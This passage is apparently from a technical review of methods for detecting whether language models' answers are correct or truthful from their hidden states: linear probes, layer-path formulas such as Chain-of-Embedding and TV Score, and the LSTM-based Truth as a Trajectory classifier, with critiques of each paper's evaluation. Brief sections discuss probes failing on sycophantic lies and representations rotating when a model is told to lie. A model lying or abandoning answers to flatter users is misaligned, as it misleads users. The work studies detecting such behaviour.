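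The paper doesn't define accuracy, so it is unclear how far most of these figures are above chance. Comparing probes on the same benchmark is safer. The probe trained on ARC-Easy scored 75.6% on ARC-Challenge, slightly more than the probe trained on ARC-Challenge itself. Probes trained on other benchmarks did much worse on BoolQ, where chance is 50%. They scored between 50.3% and 66.5%, compared with 83.7% for the probe trained on BoolQ. BoolQ is the only yes-or-no benchmark of the nine, so its format may explain the poor transfer.

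Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue against a general truth direction. They had three models answer questions from seven datasets: three on general knowledge, two on arithmetic, and one each on reading comprehension and biology. Another language model marked the answers, and they trained logistic regressions to predict the marks from the hidden state at the end of each answer. Probes trained on one general-knowledge dataset also worked on the others, but the biology and arithmetic probes mostly worked only on their own subjects.

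Probes trained on a mix of six datasets still did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted sum of the directions from the other six datasets' probes also did worse than that probe, as did a more flexible system of 16 small neural networks.

They then tried to keep the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers a probe classified as correct, to at most 30% on an unfamiliar dataset. With the default threshold, the rate averaged 34% and exceeded 69% in a fifth of the tests. The most cautious way of setting the threshold reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then identified only 24% of correct answers, down from 52%.

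Poulis and colleagues found that transfer also depends on how much work it takes to check a statement. They wrote sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. The drop began at three cities, when checking each city against the stated country is no longer enough and the model has to count. In arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. But a probe trained on one-operation sums averaged 0.96 on simple facts about cities, which is evidence against completely separate directions for facts and arithmetic.

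### How orthogonal is orthogonal?

Azizian and colleagues attribute the failures to the angles between probes. Most of their pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. Orthogonal directions are at right angles and have a cosine of 0, while a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of 0, so many of the paper's pairs could be related. Cosine also explained only 35% of the variation in transfer, which is too little to support the paper's claim that the angle causes the failures.

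Ordinary cosine can be a misleading way to compare probes because hidden states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. For example, two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. But if the first number in the hidden states has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two vary independently, then the second number barely affects either probe's score. The scores correlate at 0.98, so the probes classify most inputs the same way.

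Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this with a cosine weighted by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data's hidden states:

(w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

This weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe trained on the target data was almost always right on that data, so any probe that agreed with it was right too. The formula requires a probe trained on the target task, so it can't predict transfer to a task without labels. Still, the result shows that a small ordinary cosine is poor evidence that two probes detect different things.

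### One direction or several

Ying and colleagues propose that language models have both general and task-specific truth directions. They trained a separate probe on Llama 3.3 70B for each of five kinds of true and false statements (definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics). Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but all five did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Yet a single probe trained on all the data, including the lies, did about as well on each dataset as the best specialised probe.

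Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on all their datasets together, and it performed nearly as well as the specialised ones. The two papers' results are therefore more consistent than their titles suggest. A single direction can work for many tasks if the probe is trained on all of them, but a probe trained on only some tasks often fails on the rest.

Ying and colleagues take the existence of a joint direction to show that the model represents truth in a general way. Azizian and colleagues disagree, and they got about the same performance by adding up the weights of their separate probes. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a sum of unrelated directions can work on every task that contributed to it, so success on the training tasks doesn't require a shared notion of truth. Ying and colleagues also consider this possibility. When they pushed Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states along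 task-specific directions, the model favoured correct answers slightly more on average, but when they pushed along the general direction, it favoured them less. However, all the test questions were factual, which gave the directions from factual datasets an advantage.

Vicidomini's study of 14 models, all under four billion parameters, also suggests that truth directions are related but distinct. It looked for a single truth axis within each model. On a dataset of simple facts, this axis had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.88, depending on the model, and a full logistic regression reached 0.64 to 0.90. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the axis's AUROC was 0.06 lower than the regression's on these facts, but 0.20 lower when half the material came from TruthfulQA. The angles between separate axes for 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a country's continent, followed similar patterns in all the models.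 *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) presents evidence from 16 models that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites.

Some of the disagreement probably arises because the papers label different things. Poulis and colleagues label whether a given statement is true, while Azizian and colleagues label whether the model's own answer is right. A probe can predict whether an answer is right partly by recognising hard questions, and hard biology questions have little in common with hard arithmetic problems.

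Armstrong and colleagues found a similar split in 12 models. The directions from ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU were similar to one another and seemed mostly to reflect which answer the model would choose. In every model, on all three benchmarks, the direction picked the right answer less often than the model did when shown the lettered options. The TruthfulQA direction was nearly orthogonal to these, and it was more accurate than the model's own choices in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41 points. TruthfulQA's wrong answers are popular misconceptions, so the answer a model prefers is often not the true one.

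Training a probe on many tasks and testing it on whole tasks left out of training, with the same model, prompt, token and type of label, would settle most of this. If accuracy on the omitted tasks rises towards that of specialised probes as the number of training tasks grows, there is a general direction, and training on only a few tasks fails to isolate it. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* comes closest to this experiment. It used more than 40 training datasets, while Azizian and colleagues used at most seven. Its difference-of-means probe beat both of the paper's baselines on seven of eight datasets from new types of task, which favours a general direction. Nobody has yet run the same test with Azizian and colleagues' datasets and labels.

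## Measuring the path across layers with fixed formulas

A fixed formula reduces the hidden state's whole path across layers to a few numbers, such as the path's length or the sharpness of its bends. Unlike a single-layer probe, it needs no training on labelled examples, and it captures how the hidden state changed from layer to layer. If right answers reliably had longer or straighter paths than wrong ones, anyone with access to the hidden states could check an answer with a little arithmetic. Researchers have proposed several such formulas, but so far none has reliably identified right answers.

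### Six measures of a path

Damirchi and colleagues use measures from the physics of motion, treating each layer as one time step. Let d(l) = h(l+1) − h(l) be the displacement at layer l, and ‖d(l)‖ its length. In a toy example with two numbers per hidden state, the path runs from (0, 0) through (3, 4) and (6, 8) to (6, 13), so its displacements are (3, 4), (3, 4) and (0, 5).

| Measure | Formula | Toy path |
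|---|---|---|
| Velocity, v(l) | ‖d(l)‖ | 5, 5, 5 |
| Acceleration, a(l) | v(l) − v(l−1) | 0, 0 |
| Jerk | a(l) − a(l−1) | 0 |
| "Directional curvature" | Cosine of the angle between d(l) and d(l−1) | 1, 0.8 |
| Kinematic curvature | ‖d(l) − d(l−1)‖ / ‖d(l)‖² | 0, 0.126 |
| Arc length | Sum of all the velocities | 15 |

Velocity here means only speed, without the direction it has in physics. Acceleration and jerk are therefore zero on the toy path even though it bends at (6, 8), and only the two curvatures reflect the bend.

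"Directional curvature" is a confusing name for a cosine. It is 1 when the path continues straight on, 0 when it turns at a right angle, and −1 when it reverses direction. The paper's claim that higher values indicate "more abrupt directional changes" is backwards, because higher values mean a straighter path. Kinematic curvature is flawed because it also responds to changes in speed. If a displacement of (6, 8) follows one of (3, 4), the path is straight, but its kinematic curvature is 0.05.

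### A test with the answers known

Damirchi and colleagues tested these measures on four reasoning benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They selected among candidate answers by applying a rule, such as "choose the candidate with the highest velocity", to each answer's path. They used the correct answers to find the rules that worked best, which favours the formulas because a real user would have to choose a rule in advance.

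Velocity did best, but even with this advantage no measure was reliable across datasets. The baseline was the model's own accuracy, measured by scoring each candidate by the probability the model gave its words, adjusted for length. On Llama, velocity beat this baseline on some benchmarks but not consistently. The results for Qwen were even less consistent, and the paper's account of them is unclear. According to the main text, no measure came close to the model's own accuracy, except possibly on ARC-Easy, but according to a figure caption, velocity exceeded it, though not consistently.

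The paths in this test covered every token of the question and answer. Using only the answer's tokens, only the last token, or an average over tokens made the results worse. One possible reason is that the other tokens contain useful information. Another is that an arc length summed over all tokens grows with the number of tokens, so a rule based on it would partly select answers by length.

### Chain-of-Embedding

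The size of the steps looks more informative when the model has written the answer itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, had seven models reason their way to answers in four domains. At each layer they averaged the hidden states of all the answer's tokens, which left one path per answer. They call this path a Chain-of-Embedding (CoE), and they take two measurements from each step:

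M(l) = ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖

A(l) = the angle between h(l) and h(l+1)

M is the velocity again, but A is a new measurement that compares the directions of two hidden states from the origin, whereas directional curvature compares two displacements. On the toy path, the angle between (3, 4) and (6, 8) is zero because both points lie on one line through the origin, and the angle between (6, 8) and (6, 13) is 12°. A depends on the path's position as well as its displacements. Shifting the whole toy path by (100, 0) changes no displacement, yet it reduces the 12° to less than 3°.

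The first of their two scores, CoE-R, divides each M by the distance between the first and last hidden states, divides each A by the angle between them, and averages the differences:

CoE-R = average of [M(l) / M(first, last) − A(l) / A(first, last)]

The first part measures how much longer the path is than a straight line from its start to its end. The toy path has a length of 15 but ends 14.3 from its start. In Qwen2-7B, the paths for correct answers were less direct and had smaller angles than those for incorrect answers, so a high CoE-R should indicate a correct answer.

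The second score, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow of length M pointing at angle A, averages the arrows and takes the length of the result. When the angles are similar, this is close to the average step length. The angle made little difference in three of the four models with a breakdown of results, where step length alone came within 0.024 of CoE-C's AUROC in every domain. In the fourth, Llama 2 7B, adding the angle raised the AUROC by up to 0.09.

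These are the AUROCs for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, averaged over the seven models:

| Domain | CoE-R | CoE-C | Best of ten other label-free methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.694 | 0.752 | 0.661 |
| Reasoning | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.552 |
| Knowledge | 0.637 | 0.639 | 0.561 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.593 |

The averages don't show how badly CoE-R failed on mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B. Its AUROC was 0.384, so it tended to score wrong answers above right ones. A user without labels could not tell that the rule had reversed. CoE-C reached 0.772 on the same answers.

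Answer length could also explain part of CoE-C's success. Suppose that between two layers one token's hidden state moves by (3, 4) and another's by (3, −4). Each moves a distance of 5, but their average moves by (3, 0), a distance of 3. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of the movement they don't share, so the average will tend to move less in longer answers. If a model's wrong answers are longer than its right ones, CoE-C could separate them by length alone. None of the ten comparison methods used answer length alone.

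Wang and colleagues also compared CoE with a probe trained on TruthfulQA. The probe did better on TruthfulQA (0.835 against 0.747 for CoE-C), but it fell slightly below chance on two mathematics datasets and on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require theorems. CoE-C scored 0.605 to 0.750 on those three datasets. A formula that works where a probe fails to transfer is useful, but a probe trained on other mathematics problems would have been a stronger baseline.

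A later test by other researchers was less favourable. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, used CoE as a baseline for their own method, which follows generated tokens. On six benchmarks with DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning, CoE's AUROC ranged from 0.500 to 0.647, and a trained probe's ranged from 0.710 to 0.844. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, CoE scored 0.565, while the model's highest-probability score, which also needs no labels, reached 0.742.

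### Unfamiliar mathematics problems

The group behind CoE had already used paths across layers for out-of-distribution detection in the established sense, to flag unfamiliar inputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 360 arithmetic word problems from a set called MultiArith. At each layer, they calculated the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the hidden states for these familiar problems, again averaged over output tokens. They then measured how far a new problem was from the familiar ones:

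f(l) = (h(l) − μ(l))ᵀ Σ(l)⁻¹ (h(l) − μ(l))

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the familiar problems vary little. Their TV Score ("trajectory volatility") is the average over the layers of |f(l) − f(l−1)|, the absolute change in this distance from one layer to the next. A problem that stayed equally far from the familiar ones at every layer would therefore score zero, however far away it was.

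The TV Score separated MultiArith from competition mathematics with an AUROC of 0.988, and from five other sets of simpler word problems with an average of 0.926. The best alternatives reached 0.856 and 0.603. Plain step lengths were similar for familiar and unfamiliar problems until about layer 20 of 32. After that, the steps soon became short again for familiar problems but stayed long for unfamiliar ones.

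Their explanation is that answers to mathematics problems use few distinct tokens, so paths that start far apart must end close together and are more likely to differ along the way. The formal proof assumes that the hidden states at different layers are independent. This assumption fits a residual stream poorly, because each layer builds on the one before.

Motion alone probably did not produce the result either. A variant of the score replaces the hidden states with their differences between layers. For Llama 2, this variant's AUROC on the five similar datasets was only 0.570, even though the paper reports the best of five versions. For GPT2-XL, a smaller and older model, the variant did about as well as the original score or slightly better.

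A model can still answer an unfamiliar problem correctly, and the TV Score's correlation with correctness was only 0.12 to 0.16. Even that may overstate the connection, because the calculation mixed familiar and unfamiliar problems, and a model fine-tuned on MultiArith probably gets more of the familiar ones right.

### Curvature and emotive wording

Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference*, uses a curvature formula that avoids the flaw in kinematic curvature:

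κ = √(‖a‖²‖v‖² − (a·v)²) / ‖v‖³

Here the vectors v and a are the velocity and acceleration, estimated from three successive hidden states. If the path speeds up without turning, a and v point the same way and κ is zero.

Manson also measures length differently, first multiplying each vector by the matrix that converts the final hidden state into output scores. A displacement is therefore long if it would change those scores a lot. This filters out movement that has no bearing on the output, but it can also remove information that later layers use and that has no direct effect on the scores. Velocity measured this way is called "salience".

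The experiment used 20 sets of prompts and two small models, Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b. Each set had a neutral prompt and four variants worded to be moderately or strongly positive or negative. In one set, the neutral prompt was "Before presenting your findings, practice your delivery repeatedly", and the variants ended in "nervously", "desperately", "eagerly" and "passionately".

The effects on average curvature were tiny. In LLaMA, the average was 0.0743 for neutral prompts and 0.0750 for strongly negative ones, the highest of the variants. Manson then tested whether strong wording changed the path more than moderate wording did. Two of the eight comparisons were statistically significant, both for positive wording in LLaMA.

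Manson concludes that emotive wording reliably alters the path. But replacing any word alters it, and because the analysis averages absolute differences, the changes can't cancel out. Showing that emotion matters would require comparing these changes with the effect of swapping in a neutral synonym, and Manson acknowledges that this control is missing. Manson also didn't check whether curvature was related to what the models went on to write.

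In LLaMA, salience and curvature had a correlation of −0.89, which Manson interprets as a trade-off between moving far and turning sharply. Some of this correlation follows from the formula, because doubling every coordinate of the toy path doubles its steps and halves its curvature without changing its angles.

### Logic as a flow

Damirchi and colleagues consider their velocity result consistent with *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which argues that logic governs the velocity of a model's reasoning. But the two papers measure different things. Zhou and colleagues use only the final layer, where they average the hidden states of the tokens in each step of a proof and follow these averages from one step to the next. Their path therefore runs across tokens rather than layers, and their velocity has a direction as well as a magnitude.

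They used GPT-5 to create 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps and to rewrite them on 20 topics and in four languages, for 2,430 sequences in all. They then compared sequences that shared a logical structure, a topic or a language. For position and velocity they used cosine similarity. For curvature they took the circle through each three successive points, used one divided by its radius, and correlated the results between sequences. (At the toy path's bend this also gives 0.126.) The results for LLaMA3 8B were typical:

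| What the sequences share | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical structure | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Topic | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Language | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Position mostly reflects the language, while curvature mostly reflects the logical structure. Velocity follows the same pattern as curvature, but a similarity of 0.15 is weak. In a test on Qwen3 0.6B, shuffling the steps reduced the velocity and curvature similarities to between 0.02 and 0.04 and left position largely unchanged.

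Zhou and colleagues conclude that language models internalise logic. The curvature result is striking, particularly across languages, but rewritings of one template probably share more than logic, and that could explain it. For example, the fifth step may always be a long conditional, and the sixth a short conclusion that repeats half of it. Shuffling destroys that layout along with the logic. A better control would keep the layout and make one inference invalid.

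The study did not compare valid with invalid proofs, so it offers no evidence that velocity or curvature can detect an error. The paper also says its measures cannot be meaningfully related to the accuracy of a model's output.

### Same length, different direction

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) compares right and wrong answers. One of its 300 prompts describes an ambulance responding to an emergency in the US and ends with "Dial:". Marín appends either the right answer, 911, or a wrong one, 999, and reads the last token's hidden state at every layer. Subtracting the hidden state for the prompt alone gives a difference we can call the answer's offset. Unlike a displacement, which compares two layers for one text, an offset compares two texts at the same layer.

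Averaged over the prompts, the offsets of right and wrong answers had almost the same length, with a ratio between 0.97 and 1.02 at the depths reported for three models. The offsets pointed in different directions, with a cosine of 0.69 in LLaMA-2 13B and 0.65 in Mistral 7B halfway up the network. Marín concludes that models distinguish right answers from wrong ones by rotation and not by scale, so methods that compare magnitudes will miss the signal. An average ratio near 1 doesn't quite establish this, because large differences in individual pairs can cancel out.

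The rotation may not be about truth either, since any two different words should produce different directions. The study included 52 neutral prompts for which the "right" answer did not depend on factual knowledge. In LLaMA-2, the cosine between the two hidden states fell to 0.59 on these prompts, compared with 0.49 on the prompts that required specific facts. About four-fifths of the divergence therefore appeared even when the answer did not depend on facts.

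The study's second claim is that models actively suppress the right answer after reading a wrong one. Marín converted each layer's hidden state into output scores and calculated the right answer's share of the probability given to the two candidates. After a wrong answer, this share fell as low as 0.08 in the two larger models. After a right answer, it rose to between 0.77 and 0.90, depending on the model. Both results are what one would expect if the hidden state simply favours whichever token the model has just read. Marín likewise compares the effect to confirmation bias in the paper's discussion.

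A fourth model, Qwen2 1.5B, showed none of these effects, which Marín suggests may reflect a minimum size for factual processing. A technical fault seems more likely, because the model's hidden states for right and wrong answers had a cosine similarity above 0.99 at every layer, and the probe had only one layer with valid data. In other small models from the same family, Vicidomini found clear signals in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Villuri and colleagues found them in the even smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

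Marín leaves open whether rotation is specific to facts. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, found a related kind of rotation that is not limited to facts. They calculated the direction from false to true statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel in the earlier layers and nearly opposite in the later ones. The same happened to the direction separating left from right when the model had to describe a scene from another person's point of view. Rotation may therefore occur whenever the model has to transform an answer before giving it.

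Yang and colleagues did not find this pattern when the model was wrong because it lacked the relevant knowledge. In those cases, true and false statements were harder to separate, and no single direction described the difference well. This matters for error detection because ordinary mistakes resemble these cases more than lies told on instruction.

### What the numbers leave out

For a single token in Llama 3.1 8B, the displacements contain 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. The velocities reduce these to 32, and the arc length reduces them to one. Damirchi and colleagues point out that both mainly lose information about direction.

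If the toy path's last displacement is changed from (0, 5) to (4.8, 1.4), the path bends by the same amount to the other side. It now ends at (10.8, 9.4) instead of (6, 13), but all six measures stay the same, as do the lengths and angles that CoE uses. If bending one way meant that the model was moving towards "correct" and bending the other way meant "incorrect", these formulas could not distinguish the two. The problem is worse in a real model, because a path can bend by a given amount in a vast number of directions.

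The TV Score and Manson's curvature keep a little of this information. The TV Score gives more weight to directions in which familiar problems vary little, and Manson's curvature gives more weight to directions that affect the output scores. But neither weighting depends on which directions go with right answers. Finding those directions requires labelled examples, so Damirchi and colleagues went on to train a classifier on the displacements themselves.

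## A trained classifier of layer-to-layer changes: Truth as a Trajectory

Truth as a Trajectory (TaT) trains a small neural network on labelled answers to recognize correct ones. The network receives the change in every token's hidden state from each layer to the next, including the direction of the change, which the fixed formulas discard. Damirchi and colleagues report that a network trained on one benchmark also works on others, and on average does better there than a single-layer probe. Part of that advantage probably comes from how they scored the two methods.

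### From a candidate answer to a probability

The procedure for scoring one candidate answer is short:

1. Append the candidate to the question and run the text through the frozen language model once.
2. Save every token's hidden state at every layer, and subtract each from the one above it to get the displacements.
3. Put all the displacements in one sequence, starting with the first token's from the bottom layer to the top, then the second token's, and so on.
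4. Feed the sequence to an LSTM, a type of neural network described below.
5. Convert the LSTM's final output to a probability that the candidate is correct.

A three-layer model reading the four-token text "The sky is green" produces a sequence of 4 × 3 = 12 displacements. A 100-token text in Llama 3.1 8B produces 3,200 displacements of 4,096 numbers each, or about 13 million numbers. The sequence breaks between tokens, where it jumps from the top of one column of the grid to the bottom of the next, although the paper calls it a continuous trajectory.

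An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory of fixed size from each step to the next. At each step it combines the new displacement x with its own previous output z to compute four lists of numbers:

forget = σ(W₁x + U₁z + b₁)

input = σ(W₂x + U₂z + b₂)

output = σ(W₃x + U₃z + b₃)

proposal = tanh(W₄x + U₄z + b₄)

Training sets the matrices W and U and the offsets b. The function σ is the one that logistic regression uses to turn any number into one between 0 and 1, and tanh does the same for the range from −1 to 1. The LSTM then updates its memory c and its output z, multiplying the lists number by number:

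new c = forget × c + input × proposal

new z = output × tanh(new c)

Suppose one memory cell holds 2, and the step gives a forget value of 0.9, an input value of 0.5 and a proposal of −1. The cell then holds 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.3. A forget value near 0 would have erased the 2. If the forget and input values both stay near 1, the cell adds up the proposals, so an LSTM can keep a running total.

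Damirchi and colleagues used validation data to choose the number of memory cells (between 128 and 512) and the number of stacked LSTMs (between one and three). In most experiments, they chose 128 cells and two or three LSTMs.

### Size and cost

The classifier has 4.76 million parameters, about 0.06% as many as Llama 3.1 8B. It takes 10.5 milliseconds to score a text, which adds 16% to the 64 milliseconds the language model needs to process it. For a four-option question, both the model and the classifier run four times, once for each candidate answer.

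The parameter count also suggests that TaT's network is bidirectional, meaning that a second LSTM goes through the sequence backwards. The paper describes an LSTM that goes from start to end, which would take about 2.3 million parameters with 128 cells and two stacked LSTMs. The follow-up, *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, describes the network as bidirectional and gives a count of 4,755,713 parameters, which matches the original paper's figure.

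Damirchi and colleagues suggest running TaT's classifier while the model is still generating text, so that most of the extra time overlaps with generation. But the backward LSTM starts from the last token, so it can't begin until the text is complete. A one-directional version would avoid this problem, though its accuracy might differ.

### Transfer to other benchmarks

Damirchi and colleagues trained TaT and a linear probe on each of eight benchmarks and tested them on all eight plus Story Cloze. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

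| Training set | TaT, same benchmark | TaT, other eight | Probe, other eight | TaT's lead on the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 82.2% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 8.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 90.8% | 76.8% | 65.1% | 11.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 76.3% | 71.0% | 5.3 |
| CosmosQA | 80.9% | 73.9% | 69.1% | 4.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 69.6% | 68.8% | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag | 92.5% | 68.9% | 62.6% | 6.3 |
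| SocialIQA | 66.2% | 64.9% | 59.2% | 5.7 |
| BoolQ | 85.1% | 53.0% | 50.6% | 2.4 |

TaT has the higher out-of-distribution average for every training set. On the training benchmark itself, the probe did better for CommonsenseQA, CosmosQA and SocialIQA.

Damirchi and colleagues take these results as evidence that valid reasoning has the same signature across tasks. They call such signatures "geometric invariants" in the preprint's abstract and, more modestly, "structural patterns" in the version published at ACL. The modest wording fits better, because TaT's average on unfamiliar benchmarks ranges from 53% to 79% depending on the training set, which should not happen if it had found one signature shared by all the tasks. Damirchi and colleagues suggest that TaT learns the signature better from harder, multi-step questions, which would explain why the science benchmarks are the best training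 sets.

Most of TaT's average lead over the probe comes from two benchmarks. Averaged over the training sets, the lead is 19.7 points on BoolQ and 23.7 points on Story Cloze, but only 0.8 points on the other seven benchmarks. On those seven, the probe scored higher in 26 of the 49 out-of-distribution comparisons, although the paper describes TaT's losses as few and marginal. In one of these losses, the SocialIQA-trained TaT scored 55.7% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 72.2% for the probe.

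TaT's lead over the probe was larger on Qwen 2.5 14B, which Damirchi and colleagues tested on four benchmarks. After training on ARC-Challenge, TaT averaged 83.7% out of distribution, compared with 74.7% for the probe. The averages were 85.6% and 72.1% after training on ARC-Easy, and 82.7% and 66.0% after training on OpenBookQA.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Nearly all of the advantage appears on BoolQ and Story Cloze, the only benchmarks of the nine with two answer options. That would be strange unless the two methods' scores measure different things. The paper never defines accuracy, but the decimals in its results are a strong clue to what the scores measure.

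The OpenBookQA test set has 500 questions, according to the Allen Institute for AI's *OpenBookQA Dataset* (2018), so an accuracy over questions must be a multiple of 0.2%. All eight of TaT's OpenBookQA results on Llama are multiples of 0.2%, but only one of the probe's eight is. For example, the ARC-Easy probe scored 80.95%, which would be 404.75 questions. Each question has four candidates, so the test set has 2,000 candidates, and 80.95% of them is exactly 1,619. The probe's other seven results also correspond to whole numbers of candidates.

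The same pattern appears on ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172 test questions. Each of TaT's eight results corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, but none of the probe's do. Averaging over the three training runs the paper mentions would not produce the probe's figures either. Damirchi and colleagues most likely scored TaT by selection accuracy and the probe by per-candidate accuracy. The Qwen results support this explanation for TaT, whose figures again fit whole numbers of questions, but not for the probe, whose OpenBookQA figures don't fit whole numbers of either questions or candidates.

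If this is right, the two columns of averages cannot be compared. A probe that rejected every candidate would average 68.3% per-candidate accuracy over the eight benchmarks that were out-of-distribution for the ARC-Challenge detectors, about two points below the actual probe. Selecting answers at random on the same benchmarks would average 31.7%, so TaT's 79.3% is far above chance. The probe might be much worse than TaT at selecting answers, or just as good.

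The difference in scoring would also explain why TaT's lead is concentrated on certain benchmarks. A probe that rejects most candidates scores high when three of four candidates are wrong, but not when one of two is. The follow-up scored both methods by selection on a partly different set of benchmarks, where the ARC-Challenge versions scored almost the same, with TaT at 63.2% and the probe at 64.1%.

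### Against the model's own answers and against fine-tuning

The comparison with the language model's own answers does not have this problem, since both methods choose one answer per question. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 67.9% on the nine benchmarks with no solved examples in the prompt, and 75.7% with 5 to 25. TaT's average over all nine, including the one it trained on, exceeded 75.7% for only three of the eight training sets (ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy). This falls short of the paper's claim that TaT "consistently outperforms" both baselines, although on Qwen it did beat both for all three training sets.

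Some individual results are more impressive. The OpenBookQA-trained TaT answered 78.4% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, while Llama got 65.3% right, even with 25 solved ARC-Challenge questions in its prompt. But Llama's figure may understate its ability, because it had to score each answer without the other options in its prompt. Damirchi and colleagues report results with all the options in the prompt only for benchmarks, such as CosmosQA, where scoring them separately clearly lowered the model's accuracy. TaT also scores each answer separately, so the comparison fairly tests what it adds to the model's probabilities. It doesn't show whether TaT would still do better if Llama were given all the options.

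Damirchi and colleagues also compared TaT with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and trains a small correction, the product of two narrow matrices. At the rank they used, 16, correcting a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 131,072 new weights instead of 16.8 million. They trained both methods on ARC-Easy:

| Tested on | TaT | LoRA | Llama without examples |
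|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 86.0% | 78.5% |
| Story Cloze | 95.0% | 83.8% | 78.8% |
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 75.9% | 57.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 77.2% | 52.4% | 62.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 73.8% | 61.3% | 50.1% |
| BoolQ | 78.6% | 80.0% | 74.7% |

The paper counts this as TaT winning five of six transfer tasks, but ARC-Easy is the training set, so TaT won four of five. Fine-tuning made the model ten points worse on OpenBookQA, which could mean that LoRA transfers badly or that this fine-tuning run went badly. The paper describes a search for good training settings for TaT and the probe, but not for LoRA. It explains LoRA's win on BoolQ by saying that training on multiple-choice questions did not affect how the model handles yes-or-no questions. That is possible, but LoRA's BoolQ accuracy rose by five points, so something must have changed.

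### 96.9% on BoolQ

TaT's highest score on the reasoning benchmarks, 96.9% on BoolQ, came from the classifier trained on ARC-Challenge. The classifier trained on BoolQ itself scored 85.1%. This is TaT's oddest result on these benchmarks, because ARC-Challenge's school science questions should not teach BoolQ's task better than BoolQ's own training data.

The score is also implausibly high. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *BoolQ* that human annotators were 90% accurate. A detector can beat individual annotators, who make careless mistakes, but TaT would have to do so using the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, which is 83.8% accurate when given five solved examples.

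Several obvious explanations don't account for this result. A preference for "yes" would not be enough, because "yes" is right only 62% of the time. Llama may have memorised BoolQ questions during pretraining, but the TaT trained on BoolQ used hidden states from the same model, so it could have drawn on the memorised answers too. The scoring rule can't explain the gap between the two TaTs, because both scores correspond to whole numbers of questions.

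The evaluation may be faulty. For instance, if a detector gave both answers to a question the same extreme score and the code then picked the first one, the result would depend on the order of the answers. This is a guess, and the paper does not discuss the result. Publishing the scores for each BoolQ question, or repeating the test with the order of the answers reversed, would probably show whether the evaluation is at fault.

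The headline figure averages only eight benchmarks, so the strange BoolQ result affects it a good deal. Without BoolQ, the ARC-Challenge TaT's average falls from 79.3% to 76.8%, and the probe's rises from 70.5% to 72.6%. TaT's lead shrinks from 8.8 points to 4.2, before any correction for the scoring rule.

### One token against all of them

The probe gets one hidden state, the last token's at the middle layer, while TaT gets the displacements of every token at every layer. The probe has about four thousand learned numbers and TaT has more than a thousand times as many. If TaT is better, the reason could be the extra layers, the extra tokens, the larger classifier or the use of displacements. Damirchi and colleagues ran some experiments to separate these, with the following out-of-distribution averages:

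| Input to the classifier | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, all tokens, middle layer only | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| LSTM, last token only, all layers | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| LSTM, all tokens, all layers (TaT) | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| All tokens, all layers, order discarded | 73.2% | 72.8% |

Using one layer instead of all of them lowered the score by 8.9 and 5.6 points, so using all the layers clearly helps. The evidence that TaT needs more than the last token is mixed. Restricting it to the last token lowered the score by 5.6 points after training on ARC-Challenge, but by only 0.3 after training on ARC-Easy. With ARC-Easy, then, the last token's layer-to-layer changes contained nearly everything TaT used to generalise.

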